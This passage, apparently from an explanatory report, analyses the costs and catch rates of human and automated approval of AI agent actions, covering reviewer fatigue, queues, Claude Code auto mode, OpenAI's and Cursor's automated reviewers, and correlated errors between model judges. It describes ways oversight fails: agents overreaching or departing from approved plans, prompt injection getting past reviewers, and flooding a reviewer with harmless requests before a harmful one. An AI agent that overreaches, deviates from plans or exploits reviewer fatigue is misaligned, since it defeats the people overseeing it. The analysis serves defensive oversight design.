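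For each case, a neural network receives the image to be classified and the value of n. If it passes the case to the person, n goes up by one. If the AI decides, n stays the same, and the person neither tires nor recovers. Training rewards correct answers, so the network can learn to leave an easy early case to the AI and keep the person fresh for a harder one later.

FALCON learns which cases to send to people and when, but whoever runs the system chooses what share to send. To have people decide about 60% of cases, for example, Zhang and colleagues set limits of 55% and 65%, and the training penalizes the network for going outside them. FALCON also counts all errors equally, whereas in the running example a false approval costs 250 times as much as a false rejection.

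Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on four sets of images. They scored each method by its accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between the AI and the person. FALCON scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the best of the other methods on one set and 0.9 to 1.5 points higher on the other three sets.

FALCON's lead grew as the simulated people tired faster, from 0.8 points when they hardly tired to 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. Each method was trained for the fatigue pattern it would face. Giving an older method a memory of past cases, without training it on how each decision affects later ones, helped only when few cases went to people. This supports the corrected rule's main point, that the method has to account for the effect of one review on the next.

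*Oversight Has a Capacity* applies a simpler curve to 125 labeled agent actions. The chance that the reviewer correctly handles the nth request is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − N))

If the reviewer's capacity, N, is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. The share of harmful actions the reviewer catches then falls to half by the 50th request and to 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

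This formula can be used to calculate the cost of an unnecessary request. Adding one harmless request at the start of a day with more than 65 others moves every later request back one place. The combined effect is the same as replacing one perfect review with one that catches 20% of harmful requests. If each of the other requests has a 1% chance of harm, this costs $40 in the running example. The same harmless request at the end of the day would add only the time needed to review it.

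A language model and a set of fixed rules scored the risk of each action, and the simulation varied the risk threshold for review. A harmful action counted as missed if it ran without review or if the tired reviewer approved it.

| Reviewer's capacity, N | Share of actions sent at the best threshold | Harmful actions missed at the best threshold | Harmful actions missed when everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
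| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for review was worse than using the best threshold at all three reviewer capacities. When the same paper assumed a perfect reviewer and penalized the worst misses 50 times as heavily as a needless request, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything, so allowing for fatigue reversed the recommendation.

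The shares of 64% and 72% shouldn't guide a real product. The labels mark 83 of the 125 actions as needing a person's approval or a block, far more than in ordinary work. The simulation also leaves out review time and wrongly rejected actions, both of which would be reasons to send fewer actions to review. When the reviewer can handle only 10 actions well, the best threshold still sends about 80, because an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of harmful actions and an unreviewed harmful action always runs.

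The order of the actions also affects the results. If harmful actions were spread evenly through the queue, the formula predicts that sending every action to the reviewer would miss about 61%, 52% and 36% of the harmful ones at the three capacities. The reported figures are all higher, which suggests that harmful actions tended to come late, when the simulated reviewer was most tired.

Setting a threshold also requires agreement about what counts as risky. In the paper, a language model labeled the actions while playing three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. Because the reviewers were simulated, the score doesn't measure how much people disagree, but the results show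 how much the number of approval requests can depend on whose standard the software learns.

Anyone who can make an agent produce many harmless requests could use them to tire a reviewer before a harmful request arrives.

### Reviewers who have other work waiting

Reviewers can check less carefully even when they aren't tired, because if other tasks are waiting, each minute spent on one request delays the rest. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI drafts under these conditions. Errors the team misses can come back later as repair work, which makes the queue longer.

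A single check works as it did in the section on rare errors, where an error takes T minutes to find on average, but the cost of the reviewer's time can now vary. Let θ (theta) be the cost of one minute, including the delay to everything in the queue. The reviewer chooses t, the minutes spent checking, to minimize the cost of that time plus the expected loss from a missed error:

θt + pLe^(−t/T)

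The first minute is worthwhile only if it prevents more loss than it costs, so the review threshold is

p* = θT/L

With T at five minutes and L at $5,000, as before, the threshold is 0.1% when a minute of review costs $1 and 1% if a backlog raises that cost to $10. At the higher threshold, an action with a 2% chance of harm should get about three and a half minutes of review instead of 15, which lowers the catch rate for such actions from 95% to 50%.

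The reviewer stops checking when the remaining chance of an undetected error falls to p*. Raising the threshold therefore lets more actions through unreviewed and leaves more risk in the reviewed ones.

The cost of a minute comes from a standard formula for waiting times. With the team's capacity set to 1, Bartolucci and Vivo's equations give

θ = wλ³q / [2(1 − u)²]

Here λ is the number of tasks that arrive per unit of time, w is the cost of keeping one task waiting for one unit of time, q is the average squared time a task takes, and u is the share of time that the team is busy. The cost rises steeply as the team nears full capacity. Going from 50% busy to 90% busy multiplies the factor 1/(1 − u)² by 25. Because q uses squared times, a few very long repairs raise the cost much more than many short ones that add up to the same total time.

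How much the team checks depends on θ, and θ depends on how busy checking keeps the team. The solution is a value of θ that the full calculation returns unchanged. Bartolucci and Vivo solve this for two workflows with the same number of tasks, the second of which has more high-risk drafts. The threshold rises from 10.6% in the first to 32.9% in the second, and the share of time the team is busy rises from 50% to 62%. Reviewers are therefore less willing to check in the second workflow, even though more of its drafts contain errors.

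Diagnostic services such as medical triage raise the same problem, because another test improves one patient's diagnosis while others wait. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) studied someone who runs a series of imperfect tests to decide which of two types a customer is. The best policy is to keep testing while the probability of one type is within a certain range, and to decide once it leaves that range. The range should shrink as the queue grows, so that the tester decides with less certainty.

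They also found that the range should shrink when the customer's type is harder to guess before testing. Without a queue, the initial odds wouldn't affect the range. They matter with a queue probably because ambiguous customers take longest to diagnose, so when there are many of them, more people are waiting and each extra test causes more total delay. The riskier drafts in Bartolucci and Vivo's model have a similar effect.

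A queue of waiting cases can even make it right to decide against the test results. In an approval step, a reviewer might be right to approve an action despite one mildly suspicious sign if harmful actions are rare and the reviewer has no time to investigate further.

Real people may not adjust in this way. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory experiment on a similar model in which people stopped testing too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long. Their accuracy was lower and their waiting costs were higher than under the best policy. A team therefore shouldn't count on its reviewers to find the right balance by themselves.

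These queueing models don't include fatigue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another model of when to pass cases to people, assumes that human decisions are perfect however long the backlog is. It suggests adding fatigue in future work, since sending people too many cases would then cause both delays and errors.

### Which curves come from people

None of these models uses a catch-rate curve that anyone has fitted to people approving agent actions.

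| Source | Relationship between workload and accuracy | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000-action example | Three chosen catch rates | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Warm-up, then an S-shaped decline | A test with one published radiologist curve |
| *Oversight Has a Capacity* | Straight-line decline to 20% | None |
| Bartolucci and Vivo | Less checking time when the queue is costly | None, with illustrative parameters |
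| Alizamir and colleagues | Less testing when the queue is long | None in the model itself |
| *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* | Tests whether people adjust to the queue | Laboratory decisions, but no fatigue curve |

In a section called "Real-world Human Studies", Zhang and colleagues simulated a person classifying slides of colon tissue, using a published curve in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. FALCON again beat the other methods, but no one actually worked alongside it. The paper's conclusion acknowledges that the evaluation relied on simulated people.

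The radiologists' accuracy fell much less than that of the people FALCON was trained on. For the colon slides, simulated accuracy peaks at 90% to 100% and falls toward a floor of 60% to 70%, a drop of 20 to 40 points. The radiologists' accuracy started lower and fell by 12 points.

The curve comes from *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (Cowley and Gale, 1997), which found no significant effect of the time of day, but a fall in performance after 70 or 80 minutes of screening. FALCON counts only cases, so it treats 100 quick readings the same as 100 slow ones. The much larger English study in the previous section found no significant fall in cancer detection.

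If accuracy declines less steeply as reviews increase, reviewing everything can become the best policy. Suppose the reviewer in the 1,000-action example caught 78% of harmful actions with 20 reviews a day and 66% with either 200 or 1,000. Reviewing everything would then catch the most harmful actions, about 3.0 a day, and would be worth $241 a day more than reviewing 200. Nobody has shown that accuracy would level off like this, but the steeper declines assumed in these models are no better supported.

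The closest evidence for approvals is the drop in rejections during Anthropic's test, but that drop is between different testers, so we can't derive a curve from it either. To use the corrected threshold, a team has to measure its own reviewers.

### Finding the threshold by trial

A team can search for the threshold in steps, using seeded tests to measure the catch rate at each workload.

1. Sort the actions by estimated risk, and have experts check a sample from each group. For a group with a claimed risk of 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 actions without finding a harmful one to rule out a higher risk.
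2. Start with only the riskiest actions, and measure h and f.
3. Add the next group for a trial period, and measure both rates again with equally difficult seeds.
4. Use the drop in h to calculate the corrected threshold. Keep the new group if its benefit exceeds all its costs, including the extra misses among the earlier groups.
5. Repeat until adding or removing a group no longer helps. Then compare the total daily value with that of a few very different thresholds.

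The measurements need to be fairly precise. In the example, the middle group is worth adding only if the catch rate at 200 reviews is above about 45%. If reviewers caught 33 of 60 seeds, the estimate would be 55%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 67%. The team would need roughly 100 seeds to raise the lower end to 45%, and more if it also allowed for uncertainty in the 80% rate.

If the team leaves out the charge for extra misses, its search can end with too many reviews. Suppose the catch rate at 200 reviews is 40% instead of 55%. The ordinary threshold is then 0.15%, so the team keeps reviewing the middle group and sees no reason to change. But 200 reviews are worth $7,004 a day, while reviewing only the top 20 actions is worth $7,942.

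The ordinary rule may also never settle on one threshold. Suppose a review costs $1 instead of $2, with the original catch rates. At 200 reviews, the threshold is about 0.07%, so the team sends every action for review. The catch rate then drops to 15%, the threshold rises to 0.27%, and the team goes back to 200 reviews. It could switch between the two indefinitely. Moving the threshold only part of the way each time makes these swings smaller, but the team still needs the corrected rule to find the best threshold.

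Even the corrected rule can mislead a team whose reviewers are already overwhelmed. Suppose each harmful action costs $50,000 and the catch rate reaches its floor of 15% well before 1,000 reviews. Removing a few requests wouldn't improve accuracy, so d is zero, and each bottom-group review appears to gain about $4.50. The team would therefore keep reviewing everything, for a value of about $31,500 a day. Cutting to 200 reviews would raise that value to about $103,900, but the team would see the improvement only after removing hundreds of requests.

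Starting with few reviews avoids that mistake but can lead to the opposite one. If the catch rate drops sharply at first and then levels off, adding one group may look harmful even though adding several would be worthwhile.

Queues can also have more than one stable outcome. Bartolucci and Vivo find that their equation for θ sometimes has several solutions, and they report the one with the least congestion, which a lightly loaded team would naturally reach. The other solutions have longer queues and higher thresholds. Their model doesn't show how a team would move from one solution to another, but a team that starts its trial with a large backlog could end up in a congested state it would have avoided by clearing the backlog first.

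## Improving or replacing a weak approval step

The reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions is worth $4.21 per request at a base rate of 1%, but loses $1.92 per request at 0.1%. A team that measures a value this low can help the reviewer catch more, spend less on reviewing, or rely on something other than a person. Every remedy changes the catch rate, the false-rejection rate, the cost of a review, the number of requests or the loss, so the team can use the formula for V to compare them.

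### Showing the reviewer better evidence

In the study of four approval prompts, people who saw more about each action were better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, with d′ rising by about 0.5. If the reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions improved as much and still rejected 3% of harmless ones, they would catch about 28%, twice as many. The people who saw more also took 17 seconds longer, which costs 28 cents. The value of a review would rise from $4.21 to $11.13 if 1% of actions were harmful, but each review would still lose $1.48 if only 0.1% were.

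More evidence doesn't always help people catch errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display, a long log of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 finished answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

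The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and compared this interface with the old one. Each person judged four answers with each interface, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

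| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped people find errors faster, but they caught no more of them. Accuracy rose slightly, only because people made two fewer false rejections, and the researchers found no meaningful effect overall. Confidence rose most among people who had accepted a wrong answer. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement or decline.

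The checklist may have raised confidence because it repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers based it on the agent's reasoning, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green check mark. To avoid this, the software could independently look up the deciding fact, such as who owns a job, and show it in the prompt.

### Approving plans instead of commands

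An agent can present a plan for a whole task and then carry it out without asking about each command, which greatly reduces the number of reviews. Users do engage with plans, rejecting 39% of the ones Claude presents. Suppose a plan covers 20 actions, takes five minutes to review and causes $2 of wrongly rejected work on average. Plan approval then costs 35 cents per action. At a base rate of 1%, it is worth more than having the 13.6% reviewer review every command if it prevents slightly more than 9% of harmful actions.

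A reviewer who approves a plan can prevent only the harm that the plan reveals. An agent with a sensible plan to delete old test data could still choose the wrong database when it carries the plan out. Agents also depart from their plans, and their final reports may not make this obvious.

A sensible plan can also be falsely reassuring. This may be why participants in the browser studies missed wrong answers most often with the flowchart of the agent's steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not help them trust an agent appropriately. A team that approves plans should therefore keep a separate check on the few commands that could do lasting damage.

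### Asking less often and limiting the load

Asking for approval less often saves review time and may help the reviewer stay accurate. Suppose software sends the reviewer only the riskiest fifth of actions, which include 80% of the harmful ones, and the lighter load raises the catch rate to 17%, the rate Anthropic's testers achieved early in their sessions. The reviewer still stops 13.6% of all harmful actions but checks only a fifth as many actions. The value of the approval step rises from $4.21 to $6.28 per action if 1% of actions are harmful, and from a loss of $1.92 to a gain of 16 cents if 0.1% are.

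This fails if the software ranks risks badly. If the selected fifth contained only a fifth of the harmful actions, the value at a base rate of 1% would drop to $1.18. Users who save broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, also reduce the number of approval requests, but they tend to remove the wrong ones.

A team can also limit the number of requests each person reviews. At the rates Anthropic measured, a review gains $5.91 early in a session but loses 9 cents after 50 or more requests. If a colleague took over after 50 requests and spent five minutes learning about the task, the handover would add 10 cents to the cost of each request.

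However, a limit helps only if the workload caused the drop, which Anthropic's test didn't establish. The colleague may also know less about the project. A limit makes the most sense for a shared queue, where any of several people could judge a request equally well.

### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer can judge every request without getting tired. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, it caught the same share of them however long the session lasted. It also costs much less than a human reviewer.

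Anthropic introduced Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026 as an option on Team plans, where an administrator had to approve it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). In August, Anthropic began making it the default in Claude Code for individual and Team plans. According to an update dated October 22, 2026, it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on these plans the following week.

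The automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the pending one. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, which could contain hostile instructions. A separate scanner checks content before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

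Under this design, if the user never mentioned job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name on the cluster or made it up. But when Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the command results, the reviewer did worse on a test of real overreaching actions. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts from other sources, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes to the code.

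The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it looks at the same information again and reasons before deciding. The table shows how the review performed at launch.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
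|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false rejections but lets more harmful actions through. On the real cases, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so reasoning makes the reviewer better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones, as well as less ready to reject. In the running example, the second stage is worth having only if fewer than about 0.31% of the actions are harmful, because above that rate the extra misses outweigh the false rejections it prevents.

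That calculation leaves out interruptions. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed, but Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. False rejections would reach the 20-block limit after about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone, or about 5,000 with both stages.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Users could reduce such misses by stating limits, such as which branches the agent may change.

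The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, and its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it later. Harmful actions that nobody noticed can't be in the set, so the true miss rate may be higher.

### Automated reviewers from OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, judges only the actions for which Codex needs to leave its sandbox. The reviewer is a separate Codex agent that considers the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effect. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, it denied seven. The agent under review found a safer alternative for four of those, so the user had to answer three approval requests instead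 of 720.

The 99.1% approval share comes from real requests that users had approved. If all of those requests were harmless, the false-rejection rate was 0.9%. The true rate may be lower, because users may have approved some of the denied requests by mistake.

OpenAI measured the catch rate on other cases, many of them invented. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overreaching actions, as mentioned earlier, and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers only some types of attack. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to block. On a third test, the rate was 96.1%, but a run counted as a success if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than stopping the harmful one.

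Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. It also can't catch harm done inside the sandbox, and they don't present it as protection against a model that hides its intentions.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has an automated reviewer called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it can open files before deciding, so it can check what a script does before the agent runs it. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it judges, and about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak give no catch rate, so these figures don't show what the reviewer is worth.

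### Comparing the companies' figures

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their own product on cases they had chosen, so their catch rates don't show which product is better. Anthropic's two main figures aren't comparable with each other either, because the 83% catch rate comes from the 52 real overreaching actions and the 89% rate comes from clearly dangerous commands planted in the experiment with 1,053 testers. The difference is therefore not evidence that the reviewer improved between March and August. The 83% rate is the better starting point for valuing an approval step because it comes from mistakes Claude made in real work.

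Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer, so there were almost no otherwise successful attacks for auto mode to stop.

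Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Auto-review and the sandbox together therefore stopped about 69% of the attacks that would have worked, far below the 99.3% in OpenAI's test. The two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result. Still, the gap is a good reason for a team to test an automated reviewer on its own agent's mistakes.

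### Where people should still review

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it said the feature was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, the company still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The running example supports this advice. If 1% of actions are harmful and an automated reviewer catches 83% of them, about 0.17% of the actions it allows are harmful. Suppose a person catches 5.2% of those, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught planted commands that the automated reviewer had missed. Having a person review every allowed action then loses about $2.15 per action if a harmful action costs $5,000, but gains about $42 per action if it costs $500,000.

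Letting a person overrule an automated reviewer's blocks is riskier. If 1% of 10,000 actions were harmful, the reviewer would block 83 harmful actions and about 40 harmless ones. If the person still caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, about 72 of the 83 would run. People would probably take more care with a blocked action, but the team should measure this before relying on it. Claude Code avoids the problem for some data leaks by not letting users approve them in auto mode.

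### When two models make the same mistake

An automated reviewer may miss an action for the same reason that the agent proposed it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how similarly two models behave with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Subtracting it matters because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. A similarity of 0 means two models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

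The researchers then had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, one Qwen model graded a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test. This is a correlation, and the researchers note that they couldn't make a model less similar to test whether similarity caused the higher marks.

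In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found similar overlap in two large sets of exam answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set (33% by chance) and 42% in the other (13% by chance). Using a model as the grader hides these shared errors, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one.

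Using a reviewer model from another developer would probably remove only a little of this overlap. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by two to seven percentage points. They also confirmed that more accurate models share more errors, even across developers.

Adding more automated reviewers also has limited value, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The formula from the section on adding approvers gives the same result. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between language models and another kind of automated judge, and that using one after the other gained little.

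These studies tested answers and grades, so they don't show how often an automated reviewer shares an agent's mistakes about commands. The 83% catch rate for auto mode already reflects some of these shared mistakes, because Claude itself had proposed the 52 actions. Changing what the reviewer can see, as Anthropic and Cursor have done, may reduce shared mistakes more than changing the model.

### Losing the skill to step in

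People who rarely review may be unable to take over when an automated reviewer fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that decides how much to spend on keeping its human reviewers skilled. While the automated reviewer works well, human skill prevents fewer additional errors, so the organization spends less on maintaining it.

The model uses signal detection theory. If the sources of evidence are independent, their squared sensitivities add up:

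d′² = basic evidence + human skill + automated checker

In the example with the best checker, the three terms are 0.25, 0.48 and 16, which give a d′ of 4.09. With a false-rejection rate of 5%, the team catches 99.3% of errors. If the checker stops working, only the first two terms remain, d′ falls to 0.85, and the team catches 21.5% of errors. The table compares this with a weaker checker. The organization has more reason to keep its people in practice when the checker is weaker.

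| | Weaker checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Human skill kept | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation with illustrative parameters. The better checker still leads to fewer missed errors over the long run (8.8% compared with 15.0%), even counting the periods when it is out of action. Loss of skill is therefore a reason to prepare for failures, but rarely a reason to reject a better automated reviewer.

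There is some evidence of the same problem in practice. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without it, down from 28.4% beforehand. Gan and Gan point out that the study was observational, so changes in patients or effort could explain part of the decline.

Keeping a weak approval step is a poor way to preserve skill, because clicking "Yes" on routine commands gives little practice in spotting dangerous ones. Regular seeded tests with feedback would probably preserve it better. US rules for nuclear reactor operators require both yearly tests and regular practice, with a minimum of seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Operators who work fewer shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning.

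A team can also tell people to be more suspicious when the automated reviewer is unavailable. In Gan and Gan's example, the catch rate after the best checker fails rises from 21.5% to 50.6% if the team accepts a false-rejection rate of 20% instead of 5%. This could help Claude Code users when repeated blocks return a session to manual approval, since the agent has just tried several actions that looked dangerous.

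### Confining the agent

Confinement limits the damage an agent can do without relying on anyone to judge its actions. For example, a team could give the agent a copy of a database and keep the live one out of reach. If this cut the average loss from $5,000 to $100, it would save $49 per action at a base rate of 1%. Setting it up would take an engineer two days and cost $960, which the savings would cover after about 20 actions, or about 200 at a base rate of 0.1%. A $2 review of each action would no longer be worthwhile at either rate.

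The main difficulty with sandboxing is that useful work often needs access to things outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, each new capability in a sandbox needs configuring, and anything that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. People may also remove limits that are too tight. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to full access, which removes the sandbox's protection. Copies and backups also don't help once an agent has sent confidential data to someone else.

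### Choosing between the remedies

The table gives the value of each option per proposed action, compared with letting every action run. It uses the running example's costs and the assumptions from this section. For the plan, it assumes that the plan reveals 30% of harmful actions and that the reviewer catches half of those. The automated reviewer's cost of one cent per action is also invented. At a base rate of 1%, the automated reviewer is worth more than the current check if it catches more than about 9% of harmful actions, so its exact catch rate matters little to the choice here.

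| Option | Assumed effect | Value at p = 1% | Value at p = 0.1% | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current check | h = 13.6%, f = 3%, c = $2 | $4.21 | −$1.92 | Losses are large and nothing better is available |
| Show better evidence | h = 28%, f = 3%, c = $2.28 | $11.13 | −$1.48 | Software can find the fact that reveals the harm |
| Approve plans | h = 15%, total cost of 35 cents per action | $7.15 | $0.40 | The danger is visible before work starts |
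| Review the riskiest fifth, with a lighter load | 80% of harmful actions reviewed, 17% of those caught | $6.28 | $0.16 | The risk ranking is reliable |
| Use an automated reviewer alone | h = 83%, f = 0.4%, c = $0.01 | $41.41 | $4.06 | Losses are moderate and tests on the agent's own mistakes support the catch rate |
| Confine the agent without review | L falls to $100 | $49.00 before setup | $4.90 before setup | The task doesn't need live systems or confidential data |
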